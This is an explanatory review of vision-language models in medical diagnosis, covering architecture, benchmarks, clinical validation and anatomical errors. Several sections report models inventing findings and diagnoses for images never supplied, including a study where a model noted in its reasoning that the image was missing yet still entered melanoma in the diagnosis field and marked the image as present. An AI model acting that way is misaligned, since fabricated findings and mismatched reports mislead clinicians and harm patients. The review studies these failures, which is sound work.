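# Vision-language models in medical diagnosis: how they fail and what validation they need before clinical use

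## How image-question systems work and what clinical validation means

A vision-language model (VLM) is a computer model that takes images and text as input and produces text. In medicine, researchers often test VLMs on medical visual question answering, which means answering written questions about medical images. These images include X-rays, CT and MRI scans, microscope slides, and photographs of the skin or retina. Developers hope VLMs will help clinicians diagnose disease, and some radiology practices already use them in research studies. Patients can also ask general chatbots the same kind of question.

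Suppose a medical student uploads a chest X-ray with a small shadow high in one lung and types, "Which lobe is the lesion in?" The model answers, "Right upper lobe." (The lungs have five lobes, three on the right and two on the left.) Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) use this question and answer in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* to explain how they mark a model's replies. The exchange may feel to the student like asking a radiologist, but the software produces its answer through a series of calculations, and errors can enter at every step.

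### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs that generate text have three parts, which *Multimodal AI in Healthcare* (Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal, 2026) calls the encoder, the connector and the decoder. MedGemma, a medical VLM that Google released in 2025, has all three. It extends Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose model. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives MedGemma's dimensions.

The software first resizes the X-ray to 896 by 896 pixels. It then cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving 64 rows of 64, or 4,096 in total; *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives these numbers for the Gemma 3 design. The image encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and mixes in information from the other patches. The software then averages the vectors of neighbouring patches, reducing the 4,096 vectors to 256 "visual tokens". Each token corresponds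 to a square 56 pixels wide, or about 2.5 centimetres on an X-ray 40 centimetres across.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that small objects can disappear when the software shrinks a high-resolution image to the fixed input size. Gemma 3's developers therefore added an optional step that cuts the original into crops and encodes each one. Shrinking an image could plausibly hide a hairline fracture, but the MedGemma developers found that many medical tasks still worked reasonably well at 448 by 448 pixels.

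The encoder learns its vectors from pairs of images and captions. Training moves the vector for an image towards the vector for its own caption and away from the vectors for other images' captions. Google's team continued this training on more than 33 million medical pairs. Of these, 32.6 million used patches of microscope slides, and about 635,000 covered all other kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays. Two healthy patients can have identical reports, but standard training still treats the first patient's X-ray and the second patient's report as a mismatch. Razzaq and colleagues describe how MedCLIP's designers changed the training to correct for this.

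Next comes the connector, which converts the visual vectors into the form that the language model accepts for words. In the simplest designs it is a single matrix multiplication,

h = Wv + b,

where v is a visual vector, h is a vector of the same length as the language model's own word vectors, and training sets the numbers in W and b. In CXR-LLaVA, a chest X-ray model, v holds 1,024 numbers and h holds 4,096. The researchers behind LLaVA-Med, an early medical VLM, trained only this connector at first and left the encoder and the language model untouched. They then trained the connector and the language model together on dialogues that GPT-4 had written. All of it took less than 15 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, as Razzaq and colleagues report, which gives an idea of how much a medical VLM can inherit from general-purpose parts.

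The language model (the decoder) now has the 256 visual tokens and the student's question in front of it as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, adds one piece to the answer, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer w₁, w₂, … wₙ is the product of these steps:

P(answer | image, question) = P(w₁ | image, question) × P(w₂ | image, question, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | image, question, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

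When Google's team tested MedGemma on medical questions, they had the model choose the most probable next piece of text each time. Many systems instead pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same X-ray and question can produce different answers on different runs. Either way, the choice between "right" and "left" depends on their probabilities, which are influenced by the wording of the question and common phrasing in medical writing as well as by the X-ray. This basic design has no separate step that compares the finished sentence with the image.

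Not every model follows this design exactly. Gemma 4 12B, which *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) examines, has no separate image encoder. The original MedGemma handles only two-dimensional images, including single slices of a CT scan; version 1.5 keeps the architecture and adds training on whole CT and MRI volumes, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

### Why a VLM is harder to test than a detector

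Most older radiology programs do one job each. A detector for pneumothorax (air that has leaked around the lung) takes a chest X-ray and returns a score for pneumothorax. If the score is above a threshold set by the manufacturer, the software flags the X-ray. Because the output has the same form for every patient, a tester can count the software's mistakes.

A VLM has no such list. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reports that an AI-written draft of a radiology report can identify thousands of different findings, each with a location, a severity and perhaps a change since the last scan. Louis Blankemeier, who heads the radiology start-up Cognita, told Palmer that testing every one "would be infeasible."

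Testers usually respond by narrowing the question. Google's team scored MedGemma's reading of chest X-rays on five named conditions in two collections and on three in a third. Those scores show how well the model identifies the named conditions, but users can ask about anything, and the scores don't measure how often the model's other statements are right.

### The common question sets

Much of the published evidence on VLMs comes from a few public image-question collections. VQA-RAD (Lau and colleagues) has 3,515 questions on 315 head, chest and abdominal images, written by 15 clinical trainees who mostly asked whether something was present, abnormal or enlarged. *SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) has 14,028 questions in English and Chinese on 642 images. Some are about the picture alone ("Does the image contain left lung?"), while others also need medical knowledge, such as the function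 of the organ on the right. *PathVQA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) has 32,799 questions on 4,998 pathology images. Software generated the questions from captions in textbooks and an online library, and about half are yes/no. MedXpertQA-MM, from *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025), has about 2,000 five-option questions at the level of medical licensing and specialty exams, with images, patient history and test results.

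The sets differ considerably in quality. The software that He and colleagues used for PathVQA produced questions such as "What is pale while the margin is haemorrhagic?", which mostly restates a caption rather than asking something a pathologist would want to know. Google's team dropped PathVQA from MedGemma's training data because of possible quality problems. Two pathologists wrote the questions for *PathOPEN* (2026), a smaller alternative with 157 cases. In rated comparisons, pathologists preferred its answers to those in a filtered version of PathVQA. Zuo and colleagues criticise the older sets for pairing isolated images with simple, automatically generated questions. That criticism is fair for PathVQA but not for VQA-RAD, whose questions clinicians wrote by hand.

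Scoring is another weak point. A common measure for open questions is token F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, which Google's team used on SLAKE and VQA-RAD. If the correct answer is "right upper lobe", then "left upper lobe" shares two of three words and scores 0.67, while "right lung", which is vague but true, scores 0.40, so the dangerous answer ranks above the harmless one. A good score also doesn't prove that a model used the image, since models can exploit patterns in the questions and answers. Liu and colleagues balanced the "yes" and "no" answers in SLAKE for this reason.

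### Measuring accuracy

Medicine's method for evaluating diagnostic tests is older than AI. Researchers compare a test's results with a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct, and report the test's accuracy as sensitivity and specificity. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, a guideline for writing abstracts of systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies, explains this method. The reference standard might be a biopsy, the patient's later course or the agreed opinion of several experts.

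In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who have a chest X-ray, 100 have a pneumothorax. A model reports a pneumothorax in 90 of those 100, and also in 90 of the 900 who do not have it.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model correctly identifies: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly clears: 810 of 900, also 90%.
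- Positive predictive value is the share of the model's positive reports that are right: 90 of 180, or 50%.

A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity can still be wrong in half of its positive diagnoses, and that share rises as the disease gets rarer.

Faults in the reference standard affect all three numbers. Google's team tested MedGemma on two versions of MIMIC-CXR, a large chest X-ray collection. In one version, radiologists had reviewed the labels, and the team left out missing and uncertain ones. In the other, the team kept the original labels and counted a finding as absent if its label was missing or uncertain. Leaving out uncertain cases probably removes many of the hard ones, so a score from the first version should not be used to estimate performance on routine X-rays.

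The source of the test patients also matters. An external test set consists of cases from hospitals that supplied no training data. Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026) call testing on data the model has not seen essential in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, because a model can fit patterns specific to one dataset and then fail where imaging technique or patients differ.

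MedGemma shows how hard it can be to decide whether a test set is external. Its training data included parts of both SLAKE and VQA-RAD, so its scores on those sets are not external validation. The original split of VQA-RAD also put some of the same images in both the training and test portions, though Google's team used a corrected split. The developers list the chest X-ray collection ChestX-ray14 as unseen, but SLAKE drew its 179 chest X-rays from the same US National Institutes of Health source. This overlap in source is small and may not have affected the score, but on a strict reading ChestX-ray14 is not external to MedGemma. MedXpertQA, also listed as unseen, is a bank of exam questions, not a sample of any hospital's patients.

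### Three claims that people run together

A developer who calls a model "validated" may mean that the software works as specified, that its answers are accurate for the intended patients, or that using it improves care, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means for the chest X-ray | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The software works as specified | It loads the X-ray the right way round and processes it reliably | Technical tests and repeated runs |
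| Its answers are accurate on the intended patients | "Right upper lobe" agrees with the reference standard often enough, in the kind of hospital that will use the model | Sensitivity and specificity on an external test set |
| Its use improves care | Doctors who have the answer diagnose better, or their patients fare better | Comparisons of doctors with and without the model; clinical trials |

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, made a similar distinction in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017). It calls the first claim analytical validation. However, it uses "clinical validation" for both accuracy and benefit, since the term includes whether using the output achieves the "intended purpose in your target population in the context of clinical care". Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that the US Food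 and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its own guidance of the same title in January 2026. It is clearer to keep "clinical validation" for evidence that a system does its stated task accurately and safely, on the patients and in the setting its developer intends, and to treat better care as a further claim.

Radiology researchers use a finer scale that sorts studies into six levels: technical feasibility, stand-alone accuracy, effect on the radiologist's diagnosis, effect on treatment decisions, effect on the patient's health, and costs and benefits to society. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, used it to classify the published evidence on 173 AI products on sale in Europe. They found no peer-reviewed study for 34% of the products. Another 35% had evidence no higher than stand-alone accuracy, and 31% had at least one study at a higher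 level. The search ended in March 2023, so these figures mainly describe tools that came before VLMs, which had narrower tasks and were easier to test.

Not every product needs evidence at the top of that scale. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), who ran an earlier survey of 100 such products, argue that accuracy may be enough for software that only takes a measurement the radiologist would otherwise take. This argument is weaker for a VLM that proposes a diagnosis, because its answer can change what the doctor looks for next. Accuracy also does not guarantee a benefit. Palmer reports that many detection and triage tools failed in practice because radiologists lost time double-checking their alerts. Exam scores are even weaker evidence of benefit, as Thirunavukarasu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that they predict usefulness in real clinical work.

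### How the models reach patients

The most regulated route is the authorised device, which a company sells for an intended use that states the system's task, patients, images and users. The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, 1,094 of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. That total is a poor guide to VLMs, since Palmer found that, as of June 25, 2026, the FDA had authorised none of the tools that draft radiology reports from images.

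Such tools were nonetheless already in use on real patients' scans as investigational software. Radiology practices run them in studies that an ethics board has approved. The practices include some that belong to Radiology Partners, which owns Cognita, and some that are customers of Aidoc. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut planned to start trying Aidoc's tool in its emergency departments and intensive care units that summer. Cognita and Aidoc each hold an FDA "breakthrough designation" for their chest X-ray tools, which gives them closer contact with the agency during development but does not allow them to sell the tools.

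In the third route, a patient or clinician uploads a scan to a general chatbot and asks about it. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues expect patients to move from search engines to generative AI for this sort of research, though they do not say how many scans are uploaded. For the other routes, they describe VLMs as not yet widely used in healthcare and report that most clinicians do not use AI tools in their daily practice.

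A chatbot's user chooses the image, the question and what to do with the answer. If the developer has not stated an intended use for reading scans, there is no agreed patient group or task on which to measure sensitivity or specificity. Open models raise a related problem because anyone can download one and build a product on it. MedGemma's developers state that version 1.5 is not meant for deployment without further clinical training, so both that training and the validation fall to whoever builds the product.

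## Answers given without using the image

The question "Which lobe is the lesion in?" reveals that there is a lesion. A model that never received the X-ray could still name one of the five lung lobes, and it would sometimes be right. It would be right more often if lesions were more common in one lobe and its training text reflected this. Test questions can reveal even more, for example when the wrong options are obviously weak or the question-writer's habits make the right one recognisable. A tester who looks only at the answers would mark these correct guesses as right, even though the model would have given the same answer about any patient.

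Training does little to discourage this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare two ideal models, one that uses the question and the image and one that uses only the question. The training loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answers, separates them by

loss(question only) − loss(question and image) = I(A; V | Q).

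The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image V adds about the answer A beyond what the question Q provides. Suppose that 99% of the training questions about pneumothorax have the answer "no". A model that ignores the X-rays and always gives "no" a probability of 99% has an average log loss only 0.08 bits per question higher than a perfect reader's. If the answers were evenly split, a model that ignored the X-rays and gave each answer a probability of 50% would have a loss 1 bit higher.

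Ahmed and colleagues found that including the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on which of ten kinds of material they tested, from chest X-rays to scanned documents. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of the five models they checked answered correctly without the image.

Standard training data also pair every question with a matching image, so the loss never penalises the model for answering confidently when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then behaves as if it had seen the most likely image for the question. Images are usually collected because they show something noteworthy, so this assumed image would often be abnormal.

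### Questions with nothing attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when the image is missing. They use the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that the model was never given. In an ordinary hallucination, by contrast, a model adds false details to a real image or document.

The Phantom-0 test has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, some medical and others about things like birds, circuits and licence plates. Each question refers to an image ("What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"), but the researchers sent only the text. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged above 60%. When the researchers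 added a common benchmark instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

The replies could be very specific. GPT-5 wrote a normal chest X-ray report with separate findings and impression sections. Gemini 3 Pro described an acute stroke in the territory of the left middle cerebral artery. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and both gave suitable microscopic detail.

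The counting rule slightly inflates the headline figure because it counts any confident reply as a mirage, including one that answers from general knowledge and describes no image. The researchers tried to prevent such replies by adding "Answer based on the image" to ambiguous questions. The companies' chat interfaces detected missing images more often than the programming interfaces did, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of this advantage. Software that sends scans to a model could plausibly include such a line even when the scan failed to load.

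To see which diseases a model would invent, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a final diagnosis from a chest X-ray, brain MRI, electrocardiogram (ECG), pathology slide or photograph of a mole, without supplying any image. They repeated each request 200 times. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease more often. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most frequent. This fits the filled-in-image hypothesis, although the experiment covered only one model and the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached.

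### Scores without images

Asadi and colleagues next ran standard benchmarks with the images removed and the prompts unchanged. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without the image ÷ accuracy with the image.

A model that scores 60% without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 60/80 = 0.75. Four frontier models (the most capable general models of the time) had average mirage scores between 0.7 and 0.8 across six benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 0.6 to 0.99, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

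The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses, so these figures need adjusting. The researchers used only the yes/no questions in the VQA-RAD test set. Random guessing would get half of those right, so a model that scores 80% with images and guesses without them has a mirage score of 0.63. The same problem affects their finding that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. On evenly balanced yes/no questions, a model that guesses without images scores 50%, so the gain can't be more than 50 points.

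MedXpertQA-MM is a better test because its questions have five options, so random guessing scores only 20%. Without the images, GPT-5.1 answered 877 of the 2,000 questions correctly (44%) and Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%, both far above chance. With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.8%, about double its score without them.

ReXVQA is a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions in its original training.

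This result seriously undermines ReXVQA as a test of reading X-rays, since a model with no access to the images scored highest. It is weaker evidence that the frontier models ignore the images. The small model had trained on 100,000 questions made in the same way as the test questions, and the radiologists had not. That training may have been enough to outscore people or models that did use the images.

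### Why an instruction to guess lowers the score

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by removing it and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, scores were higher without the announcement in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five.

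The authors suggest that the instruction makes the model answer more cautiously, reasoning from the obvious clues in the question. Without the instruction, the model answers as though an image were present and also draws on subtler patterns learned from similar questions. A further experiment supports the role of such patterns, since naming the benchmark in the prompt improved Gemini 3 Pro's scores without images. But comparing results with and without the instruction can't show what happens inside the model, and the authors describe their account as inferential. The instruction might also have changed the reasoning in some other way.

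Whatever the mechanism, a designer who filters questions by prompting a model to guess will miss some that a model can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro had already excluded questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the remaining 1,730 correctly without the images.

### What B-Clean removes and what it leaves

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. The tester runs every candidate model on the full benchmark with the images removed, without telling the models that the images are missing. The tester then deletes each question that at least one model answered correctly and compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. An optional step trains a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and also deletes the questions that this model answers correctly.

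The filter, run with three candidate models and without the optional step, kept 514 of 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images. On the MedXpertQA-MM questions that remained, GPT-5.1's score dropped from 65.5% to 41.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 77.8% to 52.3%. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

Lucky guesses could account for much of that deletion. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore delete about half the questions in a benchmark whose text contained no clues, and more if the tester added a fourth model. The filter also keeps questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer, since the models get those wrong without the image. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the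 20% expected from random guessing. The drop in a model's score after cleaning therefore does not measure how often the model had ignored the image.

The authors warn that some compromised questions may remain and that the cleaned scores only allow comparisons among the models used for cleaning. More fundamentally, deleting questions that are easy to guess from the text does not address cases where a model invents an image and answers wrongly from it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) lists "unsupported internal visual assumptions" as a possible source of mirages, alongside clues in the text and regularities in the dataset.

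Changing the training may help more. Ahmed and colleagues trained models on questions paired with blank or wrong images, with a refusal as the correct answer. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate on such inputs fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the expected type, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The training also made the models refuse some valid images, up to a quarter of them in one run.

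### When the patient's description supplies the diagnosis

If a model has no image, other details in the prompt can determine its answer. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) sent 11,700 requests to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a "skin mole". Every request said it had one attachment, but none did. Some began with a description such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", in which the age (32 or 65), sex and race (white, Black or "brown") varied. The models had to fill in a form with one field for the diagnosis, which they could leave empty, and another for their reasoning.

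Claude declined all 100 requests about a mole when the patient was not described. When the sender was a 65-year-old white man, it named melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. GPT-5.4 gave diagnoses for every combination of patient and image type. For a chest X-ray, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77 of 100 replies to a 32-year-old Black man and as often to a Black woman of the same age. For a white man of that age, its most common answer was pneumothorax, given in 54 replies. Gemini rarely gave any diagnosis.

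Vohra measured these shifts with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they have no answers in common. Adding the description of the older white man shifted Claude's mole diagnoses by 0.83, while rewording the request shifted them by at most 0.08.

In 62 of the 94 replies in which Claude invented a melanoma diagnosis, it wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. A person reading the reasoning would probably take these replies for refusals, but hospital software that reads only the diagnosis field would record a melanoma. Checking the form's "image present" field would not have caught the error either, because Claude had marked the image as present in all 100 replies.

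Some of these shifts follow real disease rates. As Vohra notes, melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black adults in the United States, so the experiment can't separate prejudice in the training text from accurate knowledge of prevalence. Prevalence might justify ranking possible diagnoses, but not making a diagnosis from an image that does not exist. The effect also differs from unequal accuracy between patient groups on real images.

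Small changes in the prompt could remove this behaviour entirely. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 requests from the older white man, while GPT-5.4's answers barely changed in the case that Vohra tried. A tester who used only "lesion" would have concluded that Claude was safe. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rate here doesn't show that Google fixed the behaviour that Asadi and colleagues saw in Gemini 3 Pro, because the two studies used different reply formats.

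### Blank, mismatched and damaged images

Other researchers keep an image in the request but remove its useful information. For *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) chose 60 questions from Italian medical exams that they judged to require the image. Each question has a short patient history and five answer options. They ran every question ten times with the real image and ten times with a blank one.

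| Model | Accuracy with real image | Accuracy with blank image | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

The authors interpret GPT-4o's large drop as the strongest sign of real image use. But they also report that its score with blank images was low largely because it refused to answer. The refusals show that the model can recognise a blank image, which is useful, but not that it reads a real ECG correctly. The smaller drops are also uncertain because there were only 60 questions.

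*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested one unnamed frontier model on the same questions. The model consistently answered 38 of the 60 correctly with or without the image, and needed the image to answer only four correctly. Expert judgement was therefore a poor guide to which questions it could answer without the image. The model flagged the blank image on 35 questions but still answered 29 of them, although its instructions allowed it to abstain. Asking the model whether it was sure did not expose the problem, as it changed its answer on 62.5% of questions with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one.

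A model's answer can stay the same even when the image is the wrong one. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), InternVL3-38B gave the same answer, that a mass was coming from the pituitary gland, for the correct scan, an unrelated image and a blank one. A radiologist would normally notice that the image was wrong or blank before looking for disease.

*MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this preliminary check. Each of its 1,880 tasks shows a grid of four or nine images, and the model must find the one that does not belong or recognise that they all belong. An odd image might show the wrong body part or come from a different type of scanner. The best of 17 models averaged 63.2%, against 88.4% for a human expert. The models were particularly prone to false alarms. When nothing was wrong with the grid, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly only 2.9% of the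 time, compared with 95.7% for the expert. Many of the models were small or are now old, and clinicians do not read scans in grids like these, so the results are better evidence of a missing skill than of error rates in a clinic.

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tested what happens when an image loses its evidence gradually. They started with cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in steps until the image was black. At the first step where its share of confident, correct answers was no better than always giving the most common answer, MedGemma still answered in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage, although it could have abstained. They call this behaviour a mirage even when the answer is right. That is broader than the usual meaning, since a blurred image may still contain enough evidence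 for some of those answers.

### Findings that are not in the image

Models also invent findings when they have a suitable image. Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, showed seven models 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images from a German hospital. For each case, radiologists had picked a single image that clearly showed the disease. Each model read every image twice, once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. In 74.4% of the 2,520 readings, the model reported at least one finding that two radiologists agreed was absent. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate, 51.7%, and Perplexity AI the highest, 82.8%.

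The patient details raised diagnostic accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0% and lowered the rate of invented findings from 81.4% to 67.4%. But the models often cited the symptoms, rather than anything in the image, as the reason for their diagnosis. The radiologists also judged whether each description fit the model's diagnosis, regardless of whether the findings were in the image, and 95.6% of Gemini 2.0's descriptions did. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that the model found anything in the image.

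The researchers ran these tests between December 2024 and March 2025 on models available then, so the rates should not be applied to current models. In *MedVIGIL*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a related failure. They wrote questions with a false premise, such as the presence of a finding that the image contradicts, and included an option that rejected the premise. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to choose this option 22.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 62.8%, compared with 5.8% for a radiologist who had not helped to build the test. The two studies count different errors, so the lower rates in *MedVIGIL* do not measure progress since 2025.

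### Do models ignore the images they receive?

High scores without images do not show that medical VLMs ignore images when they have them. The model that scores 60% without images and 80% with them might answer most questions from text alone and use the image only when the text is not enough. Or it might use the image every time, even though it could guess 60% of the answers without it. The mirage score is 0.75 in both cases. Asadi and colleagues limit their claim in the same way, writing, "We do not claim that models never use images".

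There is direct evidence that some models use the image. On the 300 MedVIGIL cases that require the image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.9% with clear images and 9.1% with none. Blurring the images also lowered accuracy on these cases, but made no difference on questions answerable from text alone. The 9.1% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, probably because the model often chose the option for insufficient evidence.

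Removing the image is still an imperfect test, because the result depends on what a model answers by default. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced chest X-rays with noise or a photograph of a cat. The three multimodal models that otherwise used the X-rays then said "no" every time they answered a question about whether a finding was present. Their accuracy with these replacement images was therefore the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct.

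Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question fixed and replaced the X-ray with two real ones from other patients in turn, one with the same correct answer as the original and one with the opposite answer. A model that read X-rays perfectly would change its answer only when the correct answer changed. MedGemma 1.5 changed 23.9% of its correct answers after the same-answer swap and 53.5% after the opposite-answer swap. The difference is 29.6 points. It would be 0 for a model that ignored the image and 100 for one that read it perfectly.

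The answers from Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-VL-32B also depended partly on the X-ray. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" whatever image it received. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often after both swaps, so the changes did not track the finding. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, higher than both LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4. It scored 91.8% on a subset where every finding was present, but always answering "yes" would have scored 100%.

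On questions that depended on the X-ray, the best multimodal model beat the text-only one by a modest 10.4 points on the average of sensitivity and specificity. On 200 cases balanced between present and absent findings, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

The researchers also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. MedGemma 1.5 changed 33.5% of its correct answers, compared with about 6% when the black box covered a far corner. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the finding, since other parts of the X-ray may also contain evidence. The two radiologists, reading images masked in the same way, changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers.

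*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) combines several of these checks, comparing the real image with a blank image, a scrambled version, no image and a similar but wrong image. These checks should use the same kind of text the model will receive in practice, because the text can affect how much the model uses the image. *ModaLens* (2026) replaced the original X-ray with another, usually from the same patient, and found that MedGemma 27B changed its answer less often when it also had the written report. Blocking the model's access to the report's words from an early stage of processing brought the rate of changed answers back up towards the level without a report. A model that passes an image-swap test without a report might therefore rely much less on the scan when a hospital also gives it the patient's earlier reports.

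## Errors about organ, side and anatomical variation

A model can use the image and still get the anatomy wrong. It might detect the shadow on the student's chest X-ray but place it in the left lung when it is in the right. Anatomical errors take four main forms, and each can harm patients differently.

| Error | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong region or organ | The model places a stroke in the brainstem when it is elsewhere in the brain | Doctors treat the wrong problem |
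| Wrong side (laterality) | The model reports a tumour in the left kidney when it is in the right | A surgeon operates on the healthy side |
| Wrong relative position | The model describes a tumour as lying clear of an artery that it touches | A surgeon plans an unsafe operation |
| Textbook anatomy | The model reports two separate kidneys in a patient whose kidneys are joined | Doctors plan treatment for anatomy the patient does not have |

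Radiologists make these mistakes too, and some of the consequences are well documented. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) cites operations at the wrong level of the spine, procedures on the wrong side, and failures to recognise that a tumour was close to a blood vessel. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that missing unusual anatomy can delay the diagnosis of associated diseases. Neither study measured how often the treating clinicians would miss a VLM's mistake.

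Most medical question sets mix anatomical questions with questions about disease. *SPARC-Rad* (Tripathi, Seker and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces 300 questions on scans of healthy people that test only anatomy and position. Its scoring rules are stricter than word overlap. An answer with the wrong side is wrong however many other words match, and so is "tube" when the correct answer is "enteric tube" (a feeding or drainage tube in the gut).

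### The wrong structure

In *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, Sivri, Ozden and colleagues (2026) numbered 196 structures on 30 X-rays and asked three chatbots to name them. In their normal modes, Grok 4 scored 47.4%, ChatGPT-5 60.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.7%. A slower "thinking" mode raised ChatGPT-5 to 77.6% but barely changed the other two. Average accuracy across the models ranged from 45.1% on the neck, where many structures overlap, to 88.9% on the knee.

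Many of the errors were what the paper calls "safe guesses" of familiar structures. When the numbers marked the trapezoid and capitate, two bones in the wrist, ChatGPT-5 answered "scaphoid" and "lunate", the first two bones in the usual textbook order. On the skull, models tended to name the frontal bone when the number marked the frontal sinus beneath it.

A model's report can also name a structure that does not exist. In May 2024 Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of medical models, and presented one of its head CT reports as a success because it identified an old stroke that the original radiologist's report had missed. The Med-Gemini report described the stroke as an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", but there are no basilar ganglia. The real structures with similar names are the basal ganglia, which are clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain that help control movement, and the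 basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the company changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without announcing the correction, and employees told Moore that it was a typo. After Moore criticised the edit publicly, Google restored the model's original wording and added an explanation. The caption in the blog post, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and states that the meaning of the report is unchanged.

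Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the Providence hospital system, disagreed that the error was harmless. "Two letters, but it's a big deal," he told The Verge. A problem in the basal ganglia usually needs very different treatment from one in the basilar artery. Shah also worried that human reviewers would miss such errors and that other software would then copy them from the patient's record. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was more likely a hallucination than a typo.

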